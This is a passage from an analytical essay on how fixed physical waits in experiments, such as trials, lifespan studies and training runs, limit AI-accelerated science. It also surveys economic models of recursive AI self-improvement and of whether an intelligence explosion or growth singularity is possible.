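The survey of eight researchers gives a rough upper limit on natural waiting in laboratory biomedicine. Experiments took 27% of the average project, so natural waiting can't have taken more than that unless some of it fell in other stages. Even if all 27% were fixed, AI could make such a project up to 3.7 times faster. If between a tenth and three-quarters of the experimental time is fixed, natural waiting takes about 3% to 20% of the project today, and the maximum speed-up is between 5 and 37 times.

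Extending this to all of science requires guesswork. Suppose that mathematics, computing, theory and new analysis of old data involve no natural waiting, and that laboratory work with short rounds matches the range for biomedicine. Finally, suppose that natural waiting takes 20% to 80% of any study that follows patients, animals, crops or ecosystems for a year or more. The low end would suit a drug trial that spends most of its time on approvals and recruitment, and the high end would suit a mouse lifespan study. The weights in the table are also guesses.

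| Counted by | No physical wait | Short rounds | Long rounds | Natural waiting today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 40% | 40% | 20% | 5% to 24% |
| Spending | 20% | 30% | 50% | 11% to 46% |
| Social value | 10% | 20% | 70% | 15% to 60% |

The first row treats all projects as equally long. Counting years of project time would raise the share, because the slow projects last longer.

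Slow studies make up a larger share of science by spending than by number of studies, because a few of them are extremely expensive. One osteoporosis trial at $500 million costs as much as 2,500 mouse lifespan studies at $200,000 each. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) cites research showing that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, partly because of clinical trials.

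Social value is the hardest to divide. A treatment helps patients only after a trial, but the trial depends on earlier laboratory work and sometimes on mathematics, so crediting the whole benefit to the trial would exaggerate the importance of slow studies. Giving long studies 40% of the value and splitting the rest equally between the other two kinds would produce a range of about 9% to 38%.

These shares describe current research. If AI made everything instant except the waiting, long studies would account for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the remaining time, based on the figures in the first row, although they are only a fifth of projects.

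AI could also make some waits longer. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that treatments aimed at narrower groups would leave fewer eligible patients for each trial. If a drug suits only a third of patients, recruiting the same number takes three times as long. But a well-targeted drug may also work better. To show that a drug halves the rate of bad outcomes, a trial needs to record only about a quarter as many of those outcomes as it would to show a 30% cut, so a trial with a third as many patients could finish just as soon.

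### Mathematics without physical waits

Mathematicians don't have to wait for anything to grow, age or orbit. In February 2026, a group of them ran First Proof, a challenge to solve ten unpublished research problems in a week. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the company's own system, Aletheia, solved six, the best result. OpenAI later claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and Tomašev and colleagues treat it as solved. They point out that the work took a large group of agents running the most advanced models, so cost can limit progress even when there are no physical processes to wait for.

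Checking the results can also be fast. If an AI writes its proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a computer can verify every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Many proofs are in ordinary language, though, and human checking can take years. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. Its referees were only 99% certain it was right, and a team finished a computer-checked version in 2014. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, waits at least two years after publication before awarding the prize.

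An argument's length does not show how long it will take to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that a short AI answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer one on familiar material may be easy to assess. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

The backlog of proofs waiting to be checked is a delay imposed by institutions. If AI produced 100 proofs a week and mathematicians could check only 20, the backlog would grow by about 4,000 a year. Five times as many reviewers would stop that growth.

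Experimental science might not move as fast as mathematics even without its natural waits. In mathematics, automatic checking lets AI developers train a system on a huge number of attempts, which a biology laboratory can't offer. Information can also be missing even when an experiment is short. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers. The data needed to calculate the original effect sizes were public for only four of the 193 experiments.

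### Drift towards quick questions

If AI speeds up everything except the waiting, slow questions will take even longer relative to quick ones. Suppose a quick question takes 18 months of work and six months of waiting, and a slow one takes a year of work and four years of waiting. Today the slow question takes 2.5 times as long. If AI does the work ten times faster, the quick one takes about eight months and the slow one just over four years, which is more than six times as long. A scientist who needs results before a contract ends then has a stronger reason to choose the quick question.

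But the slow question in this example takes less work than the quick one, and AI reduces the work for both. A scientist could set up the slow experiment in a few weeks and answer several quick questions while it ran. Whether research drifts toward quick questions therefore depends largely on whether employers reward the number of answers per year and whether funders keep paying for the animals or field plots.

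Some experiments were getting shorter before modern AI arrived. *Heterogeneity of ecological patterns, processes, and funding of marine manipulative field experiments* found that coastal field experiments in the southeastern Pacific became more numerous between 2005 and 2016, while both the longer and the shorter ones got shorter. This may be because new teams added short experiments, rather than because quick studies replaced slow ones.

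AI adoption across fields gives only mixed support for the drift argument. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 143 million works, reports adoption above 5% in neuroscience, molecular biology and plant science in 2024, but below 1% in ecology. Ecology's low adoption fits the drift argument, since the field has some of the longest waits. But plant scientists often wait for seasons too, and mathematics, which has no such waits, was one of the few fields where adoption wasn't growing exponentially.

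Researchers could also keep working on a slow question but judge the answers by quick tests. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that when results are hard to check, scientists come to rely on easier substitutes and then optimise their work for them. One of its examples is materials science, where making and testing samples can take a long time. AI could worsen this reliance on substitutes by designing thousands of alloys that do well in short creep tests, as Grade 92 steel did before longer tests lowered its rating. The paper recommends shared protocols and repeating experiments at several sites. These would catch careless or lucky results, but every site could still stop its tests too early.

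In a warming experiment in the Colorado mountains, soil carbon fell by 25% over the first six years, then recovered to about its original level by year 23, according to *Experimental and observational studies find contrasting responses of soil nutrients*. Most such field experiments last no more than a few growing seasons. If other meadows behave the same way, even a hundred three-year studies would show only the loss of carbon and not the recovery, and their results would be misleading, as BioCON's early results were.

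A drift away from long experiments would also take a long time to undo. If ecologists started none from 2027 until funders changed course in 2040, the first new 20-year results would arrive in 2060 instead of 2047.

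## What fixed waits do to models of AI-driven progress

Research results often speed up later research. Microscopes help biologists find new tools, and AI systems help engineers build better AI systems. Economists model this as a feedback loop, usually assuming that a new idea can help other researchers as soon as somebody has it. If the idea must first wait for something like a drug trial or a lifespan study, that wait limits how fast technology as a whole can grow.

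### A delay inside the loop

Let *A* be the level of technology, and suppose each advance takes *τ* years before other researchers can build on it. Progress today then depends on the level of technology *τ* years ago:

*A*′(*t*) = *a* × *A*(*t* − *τ*)

*A*′(*t*) is how much technology improves per year, and *a* is the productivity of research. With no wait, technology would simply grow at the rate *a*. To find the steady growth rate *g* when there is a wait, put *A* = exp(*gt*) into the equation and divide both sides by exp(*gt*):

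*g* = *a* × exp(−*gτ*)

The factor exp(−*gτ*) measures how far the technology that researchers can use lags behind the newest. Ten-year-old technology is nearly as good as today's when growth is slow, but far behind when growth is fast.

| Research productivity (*a*) | Growth with no wait | With a one-year wait | With a ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.1% | 5.7% |
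| 1 | 100% | 57% | 17% |
| 10 | 1,000% | 175% | 34% |
| 100 | 10,000% | 339% | 52% |

These rates compound continuously, so 100% a year multiplies technology by about 2.7 each year.

The first row is roughly the long-run growth rate of rich economies, and a ten-year wait lowers it by only 0.3 percentage points. If AI made research 50 times as productive, the same wait would hold growth to 17% a year instead of 100%. Technology would still improve nearly sixfold in a decade, compared with about 22,000-fold without the wait.

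The better way to speed up growth also changes, from raising research productivity to shortening the wait. At today's pace, doubling research productivity raises growth from 1.7% to 3.0%, while halving the wait to five years raises it only to 1.8%. When *a* is 1, doubling productivity raises growth from 17% to 22%, and halving the wait raises it to 27%.

Real research has many feedback loops, some much quicker than others. If *a* is 10 and a tenth of the feedback skips the ten-year wait, growth is about 100% a year instead of 34%, and nearly all of it comes from the quick tenth. This assumes that the quick loops can keep going without the slow ones. They might do so for a long time in software, but probably can't in drug design if it needs data from patients.

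### Why a fixed delay rules out a singularity

In some growth models, technology becomes infinite on a particular date, which economists call a singularity. This means that growth would become extremely fast until something the model leaves out stopped it, not that technology would literally become infinite.

In a simple example, the level of technology *A* follows *A*′(*t*) = *A*(*t*)², starting from *A* = 1. The growth rate equals *A* itself, so each improvement speeds up the next, and *A* becomes infinite after one year. With a one-year delay, *A* instead rises at a rate equal to the square of its level a year earlier. If *A* was 1 throughout the year before the start, it reaches 2 after one year, 4.3 after two, 13 after three and about 78 after four. Growth keeps accelerating, but *A* is finite on every date.

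The same holds for any fixed delay, as long as all the feedback passes through it. During a period as long as the delay, progress depends only on technology levels reached before the period began. Those levels are finite, so progress during the period is finite too. The next period then starts from a finite level, and the same argument applies.

Growth could still be fast. If the delay in the example were a week instead of a year, and research were 52 times as productive, *A* would reach 78 in a month.

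Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a delay of this kind to study AI systems that help build their successors. He defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, that compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

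Adding researchers or computing power speeds up this amplification only to a point. As research effort grows, the rate of amplification approaches ln(*R*)/*τ*, where *R* is the reproduction number and *τ* is the length of a cycle. If *R* is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gain from an improvement can double no faster than every six months. Cutting the cycle to three months would double the maximum rate.

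Burtsev also simulated several futures with a six-month delay. Without feedback, progress from roughly human-level AI to a much stronger system took 72 years. With the strongest feedback he tried, it took less time than the delay itself, which is possible because AI was already improving fast six months earlier. He chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, so the simulations aren't forecasts, but they show that a short fixed delay does little to prevent a sudden jump.

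### A million guesses or four rounds

A laboratory facing a long wait can test more candidates in each round. How much this helps depends on how the candidates vary. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of a random batch lies this far above the average:

| Candidates in one round | Best one, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
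| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Testing 100,000 times as many candidates puts the best one only about three times as far above average. Selection intensity in the breeder's equation has the same diminishing returns.

Several small rounds can do better than one large one. Suppose each round tests ten variations on the last round's winner, and the variations differ from one another as much as the first ten did. Four rounds then reach 6.2 standard deviations with 40 candidates, which beats the best of a million tested in one round. But four rounds take four times as long. If each round takes three years, testing a million candidates in one round gives a decent result nine years sooner.

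In some cases, testing more candidates per round beats running more rounds. If the variation halves each round because the easy improvements run out, rounds of ten gain at most 3.1 first-round standard deviations in total, however many rounds there are. Testing more candidates at once also helps when a few are far better than the rest. If candidates twice as good are only four times rarer, the best of a million is about 300 times as good as the best of ten.

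An AI could screen a million candidates by computer without any wait, but its predictions would be imperfect. If they had a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, its top choice would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, no better than the best of ten physically tested candidates. The gain would also be smaller if the candidates were similar. If half of the variation in quality came from something they all shared, the best of a million would be only 3.4 standard deviations above the batch's average, instead of 4.9.

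Similarly, adding more researchers does not necessarily make up for lower quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to a standard model in which enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The objection holds in practice if the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. If Radford's typical idea were six standard deviations better than a student's, the students would need several hundred million ideas before the best of them could be expected to match it. Somebody would then have to find that idea, which could mean testing them all.

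### Whether money can stand in for time

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another. Progress is proportional to an average of the tasks' outputs that gives the most weight to the tasks with the lowest output. A parameter, *θ*, sets how strongly the average favors those tasks, and when *θ* is −1, the average is the harmonic mean. In that case, if two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, progress only doubles.

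An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated *θ* in hundreds of scientific and technical fields from differences between the people working on each project. The estimates were below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. As an informal check from his own field, economics, Jones notes that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly that much.

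Jones assumes that about a third of research spending now goes on machines and other non-labour costs, and works out how much faster research could progress on a fixed budget if AI were infinitely good at its tasks. His limits depend on a laboratory's ability to move money between tasks. If the machine tasks, which take a third of the budget, became infinitely productive, then by Amdahl's law, progress would be 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could then spend the freed third on the remaining tasks, which would get 1.5 times as much money and produce 1.5 times as much. Multiplying the two gains gives Jones's figure of 2.25.

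Separating the two steps shows how much of each limit comes from moving money.

| What AI does infinitely well | Jones's limit | Limit if extra money can't speed up the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 1.44× | 1.2× |
| All of the machine tasks | 2.25× | 1.5× |
| All of the machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 4× | 2× |
| All of the machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 225× | 15× |

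The right-hand column is the better guide when the remaining tasks are fixed waits. The tasks in Jones's model have no duration, and doubling the research budget doubles the rate of progress, so money can substitute for time. That makes sense for throughput but not for the latency of a single chain of experiments.

Jones finds that Amodei's powerful AI can't make progress ten times faster unless it takes over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do, however well it does them. If money can't speed up the remaining tasks, that share rises to about 85%.

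Jones expects large gains in mathematics and software, where nearly all tasks are cognitive, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. He also warns that the first jump may overstate the long-run gain, because progress often gets harder as it continues. But even a modest rise in yearly productivity growth, from 1.8% to 2.6%, would multiply living standards about 50-fold over 150 years, compared with about 15-fold at the present rate.

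### A ceiling on parallel research

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that a second identical factory doubles the number of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper adds nothing. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

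His example is a robot factory trying to double its productivity. Even an enormous team of today's engineers couldn't do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trying everything at once is impossible too. He calculates that just storing every possible version of a large AI model, with each of its ten trillion parameters reduced to a single bit, would take a structure so big that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe.

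Trammell therefore puts a ceiling on useful research effort at any moment. Better tools for dividing work and coordinating researchers can raise the ceiling. Effective research is then whichever is smaller, the amount of effort available or the amount that the ceiling allows. What happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

1. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, it never matters, and the usual models hold.
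2. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology advances, growth still explodes, but later.
3. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate for ever.

Suppose each doubling of technology makes further progress twice as hard but also produces four times as many AI researchers. If all of them are useful, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes one year, infinitely many doublings take 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., or two years. If the ceiling on useful researchers only triples with each doubling, each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the last and the total is three years. If the ceiling only doubles, every doubling of technology takes a year and there is no explosion.

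Two things keep the ceiling down in AI research. Some computations within an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, a delay that faster chips can shorten but more chips can't. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell therefore expects a large but finite one-time rise in the ceiling.

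He also lists ways that AI could speed up research without more researchers. AI systems might get better at choosing what to work on, and developers might learn to make them think less alike. Copies of a model currently share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Waits could still shrink under Trammell's ceiling, because a better simulator could let the robot factory test changes in parallel. For a study of ageing in mice, the equivalent would be a reliable early marker. Without something like that, extra researchers would mostly give the laboratory more ideas to test in the same round.

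### Training runs as a wait

AI development has its own wait, because the training run for a large model takes months of computing and engineers normally start from scratch for each new generation. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, examines how much this would slow progress once AI did all AI research. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

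Davidson estimates that, without retraining, AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. To double the pace with retraining, developers would also have to halve the length of a training run. They could use a sixth doubling to do this, by training an equally good model with half the computing instead of a better model with the same amount. With six doublings instead of five, acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case, where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two.

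He also built a simple simulation in which AI research has just become fully automated. The table gives the months until the simulated AI becomes infinitely capable.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. These slowdowns are much larger than the first estimate of 20% because the simulation starts with long training runs, whereas that estimate assumes developers have already shortened them as progress sped up. Retraining would therefore slow progress more after a sudden shift to automated research than after a gradual one.

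In both estimates, the wait shrinks as AI improves. Davidson notes that this depends on engineers being able to divide a training run among enough chips, and that retraining could slow progress much more if they couldn't. If every run took at least 100 days, developers could train at most three or four successive generations a year. If all the feedback had to pass through those runs, the fixed-delay argument would apply and there would be no singularity.

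But some improvements don't need a new training run. Developers can give a finished model better tools, better instructions or more efficient software, and Davidson thinks this could allow very fast progress. Eth (2025) also finds possible ways around long training runs and the cost of computing for experiments. Neither Davidson nor Eth can tell how far such improvements would go before researchers needed a new model.

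*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limited computing for experiments and limited training data may slow software progress. A shortage of computing is a looser constraint than a growing season because more money can relieve it, though building data centres takes time.

### Outrunning the bottlenecks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present a more general model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Several sectors do research, and progress in one helps the others. In a second feedback loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

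In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

In Benjamin Jones's model, when *θ* is −1 and AI is infinitely good at its tasks, halving the share of tasks left to people makes progress four times faster. If AI took over half of the remaining human tasks every year, the limit on progress would quadruple every year, even though there would always be bottlenecks. But when AI takes over a task, any fixed wait in it remains, such as the time mice take to age in a lifespan study.

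Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) expect growth to speed up much more gradually. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* applies a similar model to the whole economy and calls tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Its bottlenecks are tighter than Benjamin Jones's, equivalent to a *θ* of about −2.3. If AI became infinitely productive at every task now done by software, about 2% of the economy, output would rise by less than 1%. If it became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth.

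They then let research automate more tasks over time and run the model forward under two assumptions:

- If machines keep improving at their historical rate across US business, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, about 9.5 points a year faster than people, growth is 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite just before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

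In Jones and Tonetti's model, if 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. The slowdown comes entirely from those tasks. A permanently fixed wait would limit growth even more, since it wouldn't improve at all, but the model doesn't include waits. A new idea immediately helps to produce the next one, and doubling research spending doubles the flow of ideas. Because the model has no waits, income can become infinite around 2060 in the fast case, which would be impossible if every idea needed a ten-year trial first.

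Their results also depend on a shaky measurement. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". When they halve the estimated rate of automation, the smallest gap between machine and human rates of improvement that fits the data for US business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

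In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation to come earlier than the paper allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post gives the paper's fastest growth for that year as 13%, but the March version has nearly 10%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement mostly to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, defends the slower view by noting that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will speed up greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

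Much of this disagreement is about when AI will be able to do certain tasks, such as choosing a good hypothesis. A sufficiently capable AI could settle that part quickly. But fixed waits could remain even after AI had learned to do every task.

### Whether the wait shrinks

The models look similar, but they make different assumptions about what holds progress back and whether it will ease.

| Analysis | What holds progress back | Does more money or computing help? | Does it ease as technology improves? |
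|---|---|---|---|
| Delay equation | A fixed wait | No | No |
| Burtsev | The AI development cycle, and ideas getting harder | Up to a point | Only if the cycle gets shorter |
| Benjamin Jones | Tasks that AI can't do | Yes, in proportion | Only if AI takes over more tasks |
| Trammell | A ceiling on useful research effort | Not above the ceiling | Yes, at an unknown rate |
| Forethought | Training runs | Yes, if engineers can divide the work | Yes |
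| Davidson and colleagues | Ideas getting harder, and bottleneck tasks | Yes | Yes, if automation is fast enough |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks done by people | Yes | Yes, but slowly |

Suppose each round of research doubles the level of technology and the first round takes ten years. If every round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 20 years, which is a singularity. If every round takes ten years, technology doubles three times in the first 30 years and never reaches a singularity. If rounds halve in length until they take one year and then stop shrinking, technology eventually doubles every year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

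Gradually shortening the waits may not help for a long time. If the first wait is 10 years and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds take 100 years, so there is a singularity in theory. But the third round ends after 27 years and the fourth after 34, so only three rounds finish in the first 30 years, the same number as with no shortening.

AI research seems to fit the shrinking case best, because its waits are mostly for computing, which engineers already know how to make faster. Research on crops, metals and ageing fits it less well, because researchers can't yet reliably predict most slow results from fast ones. A software explosion could therefore happen while many experimental sciences sped up only modestly. Faster software might then shorten experiments by producing better simulations and markers, once researchers had checked these against slow results.

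### What researchers could measure

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Improvements also get harder to find, so the experiment would have to separate that effect from the inefficiency of working in parallel.

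A variation would directly measure the value of running experiments in rounds. Two groups of agents would get the same number of experiments, but one would run them all at once and the other would run them in ten batches, learning from each. If the second group did much better, that would show how much a fixed wait limits progress even when AI can plan experiments very well. Repeating the test with better AI models would show whether the gap was closing.

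Benjamin Jones suggests estimating *θ* with AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. PaperBench, for example, splits the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 small tasks, and the best AI system he cites could replicate about 21% of the work. Researchers could vary the effort put into particular tasks and measure how much the final result changes. For experimental science, they would also need to record how long each task takes with unlimited funding, since his model leaves this out.

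*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for estimates of how much extra research effort helps when growth is far from its usual steady path. AI would create that situation, and historical data can't show it well. Burtsev wants developers to measure how long an improvement in one AI system takes to help build the next, and how much of the improvement carries over.

The same measurement would be useful in biology and materials science. A study could check Amodei's claim that most major discoveries of the past 50 years are independent by tracing what each one depended on. It could also record how long other laboratories took to start using each discovery, and why. Delays that shortened from decade to decade would support the models in which waits shrink. A steady delay of ten years would limit growth to what the last column of the first table shows, as long as the later discoveries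 had to wait for the earlier ones.
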